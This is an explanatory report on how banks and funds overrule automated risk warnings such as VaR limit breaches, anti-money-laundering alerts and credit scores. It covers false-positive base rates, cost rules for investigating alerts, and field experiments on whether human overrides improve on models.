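# How financial firms overrule automated risk warnings, and what governance prevents it

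## How an automated risk warning reaches a decision-maker

Banks, brokers and investment funds run software that checks their positions, payments and orders and warns staff when something looks too risky. It may flag a trading desk that is over its exposure limit, customer transfers that resemble money laundering, or an order that a trader has typed a hundred times too large. A person usually then decides how to respond, and can choose to do nothing. Staff dismiss a great many warnings for good reason, but some of the largest losses and fines in finance, including JPMorgan's 2012 trading losses, followed dismissed warnings.

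A *risk warning* is any automated output that indicates to staff that a risk may be too high, such as a limit breach, an alert, a score or a message on an order screen. An *override* occurs when someone with the authority to do so decides to replace a system's output with their own judgment or not to act on it.

Automated risk warnings come from several kinds of system. A rule engine applies fixed conditions that people wrote, such as "flag any cash deposit above this sum". A statistical model estimates a quantity from past data. A machine-learning model learns from many examples which patterns to flag. The best-documented overrides involve statistical models and rule engines. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a firm dismissing a machine-learning warning as a *model artifact*, meaning an output caused by a flaw in the model, its data or its code rather than by real risk.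 Any claims about machine learning therefore rest partly on analogy with older systems.

### From a position to a breach

A bank's trading desk might hold $100 million of shares. Every evening, the bank's systems collect the desk's positions and a history of market prices. A missing trade or an out-of-date price at this stage will distort every later figure.

The data go into a model that calculates value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that the model estimates a portfolio will not exceed over a set period, with a set probability. Suppose a desk holds $100 million of shares whose daily returns have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and the model assumes that returns follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. 99% of outcomes then lie above a point 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the one-day VaR at 99% is 2.33 × 1% × $100 million, or $2.33 million. If the model is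 right, the desk will lose more than this on about one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year. VaR does not estimate how much more the desk will lose on those days.

A VaR figure becomes a warning only when the system compares it with a threshold. Here the threshold is a *risk limit*, a ceiling on measured risk or exposure, which the bank has set at $2.5 million for this desk. If markets become more volatile and the estimated standard deviation rises to 1.2%, VaR rises to $2.80 million and the desk is in *breach* of its limit, even though it has bought no shares. The desk would have to sell roughly $10.5 million of its holding to get back under the limit. Because the position hasn't changed, the trader can claim, sometimes correctly, that the estimate is wrong.

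A payment warning reaches a decision-maker in much the same way. The system assesses the transfer and the customer's history using a rule or a risk score instead of VaR, and a cut-off instead of a limit. This produces an *alert*, a single flagged item that awaits human review. Order-entry checks complete the whole sequence in seconds, and the first person to see the message is often the trader who typed the order.

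### Who receives the warning

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three lines. The first line is the business units that take the risk, such as the trading desk. The second line is risk management and compliance, which monitor the business against its limits and can object. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. A chief risk officer (CRO) heads risk management.

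The desk's breach goes to a market-risk officer in the second line, with a copy to the head of the desk. The officer checks the positions and prices, asks the desk for an explanation and records a *disposition*, the outcome of the review. The officer may close the breach as a data error, tell the desk to sell, or *escalate*, which means passing the warning to someone with more authority or independence. An escalated breach can go to the CRO, then to a committee of senior executives, and in serious cases to the board of directors or its risk committee. People higher up have more authority but see less detail. The officer can see every position, while a director may see only one line in a quarterly summary written by people who have already formed a view of the breach.

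This arrangement depends on each person knowing which warnings are theirs to deal with. Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's (ECB's) Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that where banks use AI, supervisors still find responsibility scattered across IT, data science teams, business lines and control functions, without a clear framework for who answers for what.

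An officer who suspects that the model is wrong needs to be able to ask the people responsible for *model validation*, the testing of a model by people independent of its builders and users. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies, divides validation into an assessment of the model's design and assumptions, a comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes, and continued monitoring as markets and products change. For the VaR model, the comparison can be a count of the days on which the desk loses more than its VaR. There should be two or three such days in 250 trading days. Twelve would suggest that the model understates risk, and none over several years would suggest that it overstates risk.

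The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the firm to get it changed. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls, so the officer may be disputing a warning from a model that has not been fully tested by anyone independent. The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A payment rule that fires on fixed conditions can therefore fall outside the guidance, even when its alerts appear in the same queue as a statistical model's.

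### Five ways to overrule it

Suppose the head of the desk wants to keep the shares. Five routes lead there, and they leave very different traces.

| Form of override | In the example | The next day's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the warning | The risk officer closes the breach as a data error | The breach returns, if the data were right |
| Waive the limit | The CRO lets the desk stay at $2.80 million for two weeks | A breach, with an approval and an end date |
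| Raise the limit | A committee moves the ceiling to $3 million | VaR of $2.80 million and no breach |
| Change the model or its inputs | The modelling team estimates volatility over a longer, calmer period, which brings it back to 1% | VaR of $2.33 million and no breach |
| Switch the system off | Someone removes the desk from the VaR calculation | No figure |

In every row the desk still holds $100 million of shares and would lose the same amount on a bad day. A waiver keeps the breach visible, and someone must decide again when it expires. A higher limit removes the breach, but the report still shows a higher VaR than last month's. A changed model removes both the breach and the rise in VaR, so a director who reads only the report will conclude that the desk has cut its risk.

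Each of the five also has a proper use. Data errors happen, a limit can be too low for a business that has grown, and a model can be plainly wrong. A firm also needs to be able to stop a malfunctioning system. Yet in a survey of 300 banking leaders by SAS, Microsoft and the research firm FT Longitude, 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset boundaries, IT-Online reported. SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the survey, both sell AI products to banks.

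### What counts as a case

Showing that someone overruled a warning requires a record that a system raised the warning at the time, that a person with authority over the exposure received it, and that this person decided not to act. A large loss on a risky bet is not enough evidence.

The test requires a recorded warning to guard against hindsight, since after any crash somebody can find an indicator that pointed the right way. It requires receipt because a report left unopened in an inbox is a delivery failure, which better judgment at the top would not have fixed. It requires a decision to distinguish an override from an attempt to cut exposure that came too late. An override counts whether or not it turned out badly, so sound dismissals also qualify, although they rarely become public because nobody investigates them.

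Based on the published reports, the near-collapse of the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026 does not qualify as an example of a firm overruling an automated risk warning, though it may look like one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, founded the fund in 2024 and borrowed heavily to bet on companies that stood to gain from AI. When their shares fell, lenders made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral or for repayment. According to Business Standard's *Inside the meltdown of an AI wunderkind's high-flying hedge fund*, the bank Goldman Sachs demanded repayment of some of its loans, and the fund spent the next 30 hours trying to sell about $20 billion of stocks, many of which the rival fund Citadel bought at a discount. The same report puts the fund at around $30 billion at the start of July and roughly $8 billion afterwards, while Mint's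 *Short selling, margin calls and…* puts it at $45 billion before and about $10 billion after.

It is unclear whether the fund had risk limits to breach. An investor document described by Business Standard set "no limits" on how concentrated its investments could be or how much it could borrow. Yet Aschenbrenner later told investors, in a letter quoted by Mint, that the fund had "worked to keep the portfolio within our risk parameters" until prices moved too fast and buyers disappeared. None of these reports describes anyone at the fund receiving an automated warning and setting it aside. Barclays declined to finance the fund because of its exposure to a single sector, but that was a lender's judgment about its own business. The margin calls were warnings of a kind, and the fund responded by selling. In *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*, Morrow and Towfighi also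 attribute the episode to borrowing and margin calls.

Situational Awareness may have had few people who could receive a risk warning. The fund had eight employees, four on the investment side, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, which cites CNBC. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* reported that the fund was hiring an experienced chief risk officer only after the losses. A record showing that the fund ignored an internal breach could still emerge, and would change this assessment.

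### Where machine learning comes in

More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI in some form, Machado said in February 2026. Far fewer appear to use it to raise risk warnings. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes ECB workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for fraud detection and ten for credit scoring. According to an ECB annex (2025), the ten fraud-detection banks were about 26% of the large banks that reported having such AI in production, and the ten credit-scoring banks were about 67%. That implies roughly 38 large banks used AI for fraud detection and 15 for credit scoring, compared with the 110 large banks in the ECB's data for 2024.

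Supervisors may soon have more detailed figures on how banks use AI. The European Banking Authority's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) asks banks separately which AI techniques they use to monitor transactions, detect fraud in real time, monitor staff conduct and spot anomalies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, but this headline figure does not separate those uses.

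*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 57% of firms were piloting or using AI in fraud detection, 54% in credit risk, and 52% in anti-money-laundering and customer identity checks. Full deployment was much rarer, at 29% for fraud detection and 12% for market risk, which includes VaR and trading limits. The sample contains more financial-technology companies than traditional institutions, so these figures do not describe banks specifically. The vendor-sponsored survey reports much wider use, with 299 of its 300 banks using AI in credit and risk decisions, but it also counts generative AI, and only 10% of respondents said that AI makes such decisions autonomously at scale.

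How far the lessons of older cases apply to these systems depends on a few features of machine learning, including opacity. A risk officer can check a VaR breach by breaking it down into positions, prices and volatility. A score from a neural network, which passes data through many layers of learned weights, is much harder to break down. If someone dismisses the score as an artifact, colleagues may be unable to prove otherwise, which would make the older cases more relevant. Machado argues that a bank unable to explain a model's behaviour in terms useful for decisions "cannot truly control that model". Most of the 13 workshop banks used tools that help to explain model outputs, though Singh and colleagues add that a few still seemed to lack full transparency. Opacity could also make warnings harder to overrule, if reviewers accept a score because they have no grounds to dispute it.

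Changing behaviour is probably a smaller difference than it sounds. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so it stays fixed until staff release a new version. The data shifts in the meantime, but that happens with VaR too, as the desk's breach shows. The releases deserve more attention, because staff could use each one to remove an inconvenient warning along with a genuine fault.

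The volume of warnings matters more, because it limits the time people can spend on each one. A senior person may argue for days about a single limit breach on a trading desk. A payment-monitoring system can send a stream of alerts to junior reviewers who have minutes for each, so what is known about pressure from powerful traders may explain little about the reviewers' mistakes. Machine learning might ease the load. Singh and colleagues report that it reduces the need for manual review and that reviewers' feedback is used to make the systems more accurate. If that feedback includes decisions to close alerts, a wrongly closed alert becomes a training example, and the next version of the model may miss a similar case that a fixed rule would still flag.

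## Why most warnings are false, and when dismissing one is justified

A reviewer who closes an alert is usually right that nothing was wrong, even when the alert system works well. Real problems are rare, so a system that checks thousands of sound customers will flag many of them by mistake. Because most dismissals are correct, dismissing an alert looks safer than it is.

### How a good system produces mostly false alerts

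Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 businesses and 100 of them are in serious financial trouble, a *base rate* of 1%. The bank's warning system flags 90 of the 100 troubled borrowers, a *sensitivity* of 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound borrowers, a *false-positive rate* of 5%. Of the 585 flags staff receive, 90 are correct, so any one flag has a 15.4% chance of being correct.

If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

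P(real | flag) = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

The same formula applies to rule engines, statistical models and machine-learning models, and its result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 borrowers were in trouble, the same system would flag 9 of them along with about 500 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be real.

People in the industry often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be false, which is 84.6% in the example. In statistics, the term means the share of sound borrowers that the system flags, which is 5%. A trader who complains that 85% of the warnings are wrong may be describing a system that correctly passes 95% of sound borrowers.

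### When an alert is worth investigating

A flag that is probably false may still be worth investigating. If p is the probability that the flag is real, C the cost of investigating it and L the loss that an investigation would avert, then investigating pays when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose an investigation costs $2,000 and catching a troubled borrower in time saves $500,000. Investigating a flag is then worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 0.4%. A 15.4% chance is 38 times that threshold, so closing such a flag unexamined is a mistake even though most flags are false. Investigating all 585 flags would cost $1.17 million and save $45 million.

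The same rule justifies not investigating the other 9,415 borrowers. Ten of them are in trouble, or about 0.1%, which is below the threshold. Without the system, the bank would have to assume a 1% chance of trouble for every borrower and investigate all 10,000.

This calculation assumes that an investigation always finds the problem and that finding it always averts the whole loss. If investigations worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 0.8%. The calculation also assumes that all flags are equally likely to be real, that costs and losses are the same for every borrower, that staff have time for all 585 flags, and that an investigation does no harm to a sound borrower. The conclusion holds even if the invented figures are quite far off, since closing flags unexamined would be the better policy only if the loss averted fell below $13,000. But the rule covers only whether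 to investigate a flag. Calling in a loan or selling a trading position can cost far more than $2,000, so it needs stronger evidence.

A reviewer can justify closing a flag by finding evidence that lowers the chance that it is real below 0.4%. The odds that a flag is real start at 90 to 495, so the evidence has to cut them by a factor of about 45. Suppose a borrower blames a missed payment on a client who paid late. If half of all sound borrowers and one in ten troubled ones could offer that explanation, it cuts the odds by a factor of five. The flag still has a 3.5% chance of being real, nearly nine times the 0.4% threshold.

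Even a proven data error may not justify dismissing a warning. Discarding the faulty flag returns the borrower to the 1% base rate, which is still too high to ignore. The reviewer needs to rerun the system on the correct data. If it then raises no flag, the probability drops to about 0.1% and the reviewer can justifiably close the alert.

### Why a reviewer's accuracy misleads

Suppose a reviewer dismisses 95% of the false flags and 30% of the real ones. That comes to about 470 false flags and 27 real ones, so the reviewer is right in 94.6% of dismissals. But the 27 wrong dismissals cost the bank $13.5 million. The system had already missed 10 troubled borrowers, so the bank catches only 63 of the 100.

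The reviewer's score is high mainly because most flags are false. Someone who dismissed all 585 flags unread would be right 84.6% of the time. If only 10 borrowers were in trouble, a reviewer who still dismissed 30% of the real flags would be right in 99.4% of dismissals. A manager needs to know what share of the real problems the reviewer dismissed, and can learn this only by having someone check dismissed flags.

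The usual process makes this hard to see. In the standard sequence set out by PwC (2019), once an investigator considers an alert not suspicious, the firm treats it as a false positive and does no further work on it. "False positive" therefore records the reviewer's decision, which may be wrong. The bank would count the 27 troubled borrowers as false positives, so the reviewer's mistakes would raise the system's recorded share of false alerts from 84.6% to 89.2%.

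### What banks have measured

The best public counts of alerts come from anti-money-laundering monitoring, where rule engines have traditionally raised them. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a study by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, covers 19 banks with assets of roughly $50 billion or more. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), which US banks must send to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect a crime.

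Dividing the reports by the alerts gives a conversion rate of 4%, but this figure is rough. As FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) notes, the alerts cover only money laundering while the SARs also cover fraud, which raises the rate. Several alerts can also lead to a single SAR, which lowers it. FinCEN also cites the study's finding that, at 13 banks, 42% of the alerts that reviewers turned into cases led to a SAR. If the 4% is about right, reviewers closed roughly nine in ten alerts without opening a case.

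The share of alerts that lead to a SAR varies widely between businesses. GAO, the US government's audit office, examined 11 banks in a 2020 report and described one community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs, a rate of about 0.1%. GAO warns against generalising from its 11 banks. A small survey by the consultancy EY (2018), mostly of European operations, found that 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a SAR, compared with 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in financial markets businesses. Some of the markets businesses had no alerts that led to a SAR for a whole year. In corporate banking and in markets, more alerts came from data errors than led to a SAR, so a reviewer there has some grounds for suspecting an error.

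A SAR is not proof of a crime either. In the Bank Policy Institute study, a median of 4% of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement among banks that kept records. This figure probably understates how often law enforcement uses SARs, because many investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, according to GAO's report.

GAO's figures also provide rough numbers for the cost rule. The community bank spent an estimated $4,088 for each SAR it filed, not counting software. Its nine SARs therefore cost about $37,000, or roughly $5 for each of the 7,000 alerts. If every SAR marks a real problem, the bank's monitoring breaks even when each report averts $4,088 in harm. Across the 11 banks, the cost per SAR ranged from about $300 to about $18,000.

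Estimates of the time involved differ even more. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a Bank Policy Institute survey in which banks estimated 21.41 hours of work per SAR, compared with FinCEN's 1.98. Banks have an interest in a high figure, but part of the gap may exist because FinCEN's estimate excludes running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and assembling cases.

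Newer official figures on alerts are hard to find. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), up from about 2.75 million in calendar year 2019, but these counts don't show how many alerts staff closed. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) still describes high alert volumes and many false positives as the norm, and notes that the confidentiality of bank data hinders research.

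### Where the 95% figure comes from

The common claim that 95% of money laundering alerts are false positives seems to have no traceable original measurement behind it. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* cites a PwC report for a range of 90% to 95%, while The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* cites the journal Global Investigations Review for 95%. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95% to 98% and cites Lannoo and Parlour. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) gives "over 90%" and cites Han and colleagues. These four publications cite four different sources, which suggests that the number spread largely by repetition.

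The 95% figure is a reasonable guess at an average. The Bank Policy Institute's counts imply about 96%, with the caveats above, and EY's range from 86% in retail banking to 99.8% in markets. But a reviewer shouldn't use an industry average to decide about a particular alert, because conversion rates differ by up to a factor of 70 between kinds of business. The figure also shows only that staff closed about 95% of alerts without reporting them, not that those alerts were harmless.

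### What false alarms do to attention

At the community bank GAO studied, about one alert in 780 led to a SAR. A reviewer there who cleared 30 alerts a day would average more than five working weeks between SARs. That would very likely affect how carefully the reviewer read the next alert. After enough false alarms, people respond more slowly to a true one or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

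This response is partly reasonable, because someone who has seen many false alarms should expect the next one to be false. The mistake is to investigate flags only as often as they turn out to be real. If staff at the invented bank learn that 15.4% of flags are real and investigate a random 15.4% of them, they save about $1 million in investigation costs. But they catch only 14 of the 90 troubled borrowers, and missing the rest costs the bank about $38 million. Under the cost rule, they should investigate every flag.

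The strength of the effect among bank reviewers is uncertain. GAO did not assess the quality of the banks' programmes, so one cannot tell from its counts whether reviewers at the bank with 7,000 alerts missed more than others did. A low conversion rate could result from tired reviewers, poor rules or honest customers.

### When fewer alerts catch more

If reviewers have limited attention, a less sensitive system may help them catch more problems. Suppose the invented bank raises its cut-off, so that the system flags 80 of the troubled borrowers and only 1% of the sound ones. Staff now receive 179 flags, 45% of them real. The system misses ten more troubled borrowers than before, but the reviewer can make up for this by dismissing fewer real flags. In the longer queue, the reviewer dismissed 30% of the real flags and caught only 63 troubled borrowers. In the shorter queue, the reviewer would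 match that by recognising 79% of the real flags, and would catch 72 borrowers by recognising 90%.

The case for the less sensitive system is stronger if staff don't have time to investigate every flag. If they could investigate only 200 and picked them at random from the more sensitive system's 585 flags, they would find about 31 troubled borrowers. With the less sensitive system, they could investigate all 179 flags and find 80.

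Compliance officers may have little incentive to make this trade. Baer (2017), testifying to Congress for the banking industry, argued that they have "powerful incentives to trigger as many alerts" as possible, because a report on file protects them if the customer later proves to be a criminal. Banks that lobby for lighter reporting rules have reason to make this argument, but GAO put federal fines and other penalties for breaking these rules at about $5.2 billion between 2009 and 2015.

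Evidence from real banks is limited. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, reports that a machine-learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB by Jullum and colleagues in 2020 cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Missing the other 20% is a large loss if the bank would otherwise have caught them. With the same results, the invented bank would save about $600,000 in investigations but miss 18 troubled borrowers, at a loss of $9 million. That would be worthwhile only if the average loss were below about $33,000, or if staff were too overloaded to find those 18 anyway. The review also cites work by Al-Ababneh and colleagues in which AI models produced 30% fewer false positives than traditional rules and improved high-risk detection by 25%. That gain came from a better way of telling good customers from bad, not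 from making an existing system less sensitive.

Ranking the alerts may avoid much of the sacrifice. A second model scores the alerts that the rules raise, and staff review the highest-scoring ones first, leaving the doubtful ones in the queue in case they have time. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* describes a bank that tested both ranking and automatic closure. Its alerts came from between 70 and 100 rule-based scenarios, and a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, scored those from some of the simpler scenarios. In one test, planners used the scores to decide which alerts to prioritise. In the other, the system automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team evaluated the closed ones.

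That kind of check estimates the share of closed alerts that were real, which is needed to apply the cost rule. The sample must be fairly large to be useful. With a threshold of 0.4%, the team would have to examine about 750 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no real problem in any of them before it could be 95% confident that closing them was justified.

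## Do people improve on the model when they overrule it?

People sometimes improve on a model by overruling it, mostly when they have information about the case that the model lacks. The best evidence comes from lending, where researchers can see which borrowers repaid. A credit score too poor for approval is a risk warning, and a loan officer who lends anyway has overruled it. There appears to be no comparable public field experiment on compliance staff or trading-risk officers.

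### Lenders who could adjust a credit score

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019 working paper; published in the Journal of Accounting & Economics in 2020) reports a field experiment covering 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit, and almost 500,000 borrowers. The sellers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that used a neural network to score how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit line based on that score. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the sellers received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended line, with an instruction to draw on their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw a recommendation they couldn't adjust. Neither group knew about the experiment.

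The sellers with the slider used it, and the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew 18% more than in the other group. Over the next two months, defaults in their portfolios fell 13% more. "Default" here means a current balance became up to 30 days late, which is much milder than a bankruptcy. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

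All of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the network had little data. The slider made no detectable difference to performance with publicly listed customers or with private ones that had accounts. Sellers with the slider did worse with customers that many sellers were competing for. Costello and colleagues suggest that these sellers accepted more risk to win business, since their total orders grew 68% more than the other group's. But the order data cover each seller as a whole, so the extra orders may have come from other customers.

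The experiment compares more discretion with less, because sellers without a slider could still depart from the recommendation. The average gap between the recommendation and what sellers chose was 62% across the whole sample. The researchers didn't register their borrower groups in advance, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

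### Auditors who discounted an AI system

*Algorithm aversion* means discounting a model more than its record warrants, which may lead someone to close a real alert. *Automation bias* means accepting a model's output too readily, so that someone may act on a false alert or assume that all is well because the system has raised no alert.

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested for algorithm aversion among auditors. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers had 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms work through the audit of a fictional bank. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the bank had set aside $28 million too little for bad loans. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that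 it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups saw the same evidence and the same description of its reliability.

The researchers also varied whether the bank had reached its own, more optimistic figure by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgment. When the bank had used market data, auditors who heard from the human specialists proposed an average correction of $19.8 million, while those who heard from the AI system proposed $11.2 million. When the bank had relied on judgment, the average corrections were $22.1 million and $19.9 million respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

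The auditors rated the AI system about as credible as the human specialists, and gave it less weight only when the client, a bank, presented an answer that looked systematic. That answer was weaker than it looked, because the bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices. A trading desk does something fairly similar when it disputes a warning with its own calculation.

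The result is not very robust, however. It includes only the 170 auditors who correctly recalled which version of the case they had read. When all 199 responses were included, the combined effect of the evidence's source and the bank's method was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of participants had worked with AI on an audit, and auditors more familiar with AI might respond differently.

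### What decides which bias appears

Seeing a model make mistakes seems to encourage algorithm aversion. Some researchers think people expect computers to be perfect and so judge their errors more harshly than a person's. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred their own forecasts of students' performance even after learning that an algorithm's were more accurate. Most financial alerts are false, so the people who review them see the system make mistakes all day.

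However, people rely more on advice from others as a task becomes more complex, and a reviewer who can't assess a score independently may accept it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that in a newer study by Commerford and Ulla, the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt also influenced how much users relied on it.

How often people follow a model isn't enough to tell whether they rely on it too much or too little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges followed one risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, which could be either, depending on whether they overruled it in the right cases. The review also describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate. They still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so on average they would have done better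 to follow its advice every time.

### How selective overrides have to be

Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 loan applications correctly. A loan officer reverses 40 of the model's 100 mistakes, but also 45, or 5%, of its correct decisions. The officer is eight times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct decision, yet the bank ends up with five more wrong decisions than if it had followed the model.

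If a is the share of decisions the model gets right, h the share of its mistakes that the officer reverses and m the share of its correct decisions that the officer reverses, overrides improve accuracy when:

(1 − a)h > am, or h/m > a/(1 − a)

If a model is right 90% of the time, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct decision to improve accuracy. If it is right 99% of the time, the officer must be more than 99 times as likely. When mistakes differ in cost, each side of the first inequality must be multiplied by the average amount at stake in those cases. An officer who corrects a few expensive mistakes can be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

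In a field experiment on loan applications, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found that evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions than the evaluators or the algorithm did alone. The algorithm was already highly accurate, Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), and the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

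The useful disagreements tended to come when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. According to Lu, showing some evaluators the main factors behind each recommendation barely changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more accurate. Banks may therefore improve overrides more by showing staff why a system raised a warning than by telling them to be sceptical.

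Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared an algorithm with human underwriters in a randomised experiment in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had default rates 6.8% lower. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which suggests that firms should not reserve the hard cases for people. Liu (2022) compared loan officers' decisions with a machine-learning benchmark, using more than 30,000 contracts from a Chinese small-business lender, and found a pattern that may explain this. The officers used fewer of the facts on file than the benchmark did and gave more weight to the most striking ones.

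This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, where people helped most with borrowers that were hard to assess. The likely explanation is that borrowers can be hard to assess for two reasons. One with several debts and a long credit history has a lot of information to combine, which a model does well. For a small private company with almost no public record, the problem is too little information, and a phone call to the owner may reveal something the model lacks.

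### The missing outcome

It is hard to measure whether overrides are right, because a bank sees outcomes only for the loans it makes. When an officer approves a loan that the model would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays. It has very little evidence about overrides in the other direction, where an officer refuses a loan that the model would have approved.

Risk warnings are also hard to judge once a bank acts on them. If a bank ignores a warning about a borrower, it will find out whether the borrower fails. If it demands more collateral and the borrower survives, the warning may have been false, or the bank may have prevented the failure. Trading positions are a partial exception, because anyone can later calculate what a desk would have made or lost by keeping the shares it sold, as long as the sale didn't move the price.

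Even the outcomes of lax overrides are easy to misread. Suppose a model rejects 200 applicants and predicts that 30% of them would default. Officers approve 50 of them, and five (10%) default. The officers may have picked the safer applicants, or the model may have overestimated the risk of all 200, in which case 50 applicants chosen at random would have done as well. The lender can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many of the other 150 would have defaulted, and they never got loans.

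Researchers avoid this problem with random assignment. Jansen and colleagues could compare the loans from two streams of similar applicants without knowing what would have happened to anyone turned down in either stream. Costello and colleagues randomised the power to override and compared whole portfolios. They still couldn't observe refusals directly, so in one check they counted a missing transaction as a refusal, even though some of those customers may have placed no order that month.

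A lender can also assign applications to its officers at random. If some officers are more lenient than others, the lender can learn from their loans what happens to the kind of borrower whom stricter officers reject. It can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, and accept the losses in order to learn how they perform. That is feasible for small loans, but no bank would leave a random sample of its largest limit breaches uncorrected for the same purpose.

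### Stricter and laxer overrides

Private information and leniency can both lead an officer to approve a loan that the model would refuse. Loans approved on useful information should perform well, especially where the model has little data. Loans approved out of leniency should perform badly and cluster where the officer stands to gain or has a personal tie to the borrower.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both at a small-business lender in China. From 2021, the company let a machine-learning system decide on its own. It brought loan officers back in 2023, after regulators capped its interest rates and competition grew. The system now recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

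The officers were much laxer than the system. It had recommended refusing 61% of the roughly 18,500 approved loans in the analysis. On average, the officers lent 27% more than it recommended, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

The paper's detailed results show that officers lowered profit on average, although its introduction states that they raised it. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and an estimated 13,377 yuan on the system's. The officers' terms were slightly more profitable on just over half the loans, but a minority of very bad results pulled their average down. Even after the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of results at each end, the officers' worst result was below the system's by 27% of the loan amount, while their best was above it by 11%.

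The system's profit is hypothetical, though. The researchers took what each borrower actually repaid, scaled it to the system's recommended loan size and applied its interest rate, even when the system had recommended refusal. Suppose the system advised against lending but listed terms of 100,000 yuan at 18%, and the officer lent the same sum at 14%. If the borrower repays, the officer appears to have earned less than the system, even though following its advice would have meant making no loan. The averages therefore reflect the officers' choice of terms more than whether they were right to overrule a refusal.

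Profit relative to the system's terms was higher by about 0.9% of the loan amount when an officer's notes recorded that relatives would support the borrower. It was about 1.05% lower when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, and about 0.7% lower when the officer was behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. The company assigned applications at random, so officers couldn't seek out applicants from their hometown, but they could still treat them more generously. The hometown effect weakened after July 2024, when the company began to count defaults in officers' evaluations.

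The results of the slider experiment were also mixed. Sellers made a few large increases to customers' credit lines and many small cuts, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. These changes turned out well for companies on which the model had little information, and badly where sellers were competing for the customer.

There is less evidence on stricter overrides. *Second Opinions*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses data from the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human checks after an algorithm had assessed them. The reviewers raised interest rates, even for borrowers whose visible credit profiles matched those of unchecked borrowers. The increases predicted default beyond what the algorithm had predicted.

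A higher rate can itself cause a borrower to default, which would make the reviewers look right. The paper attributes the result mainly to better screening, but adds that reviewers may also have been cautious because of their own incentives or uncertainty about the algorithm. Both explanations could be true, since a reviewer can correctly identify the riskier borrowers and still charge them too much.

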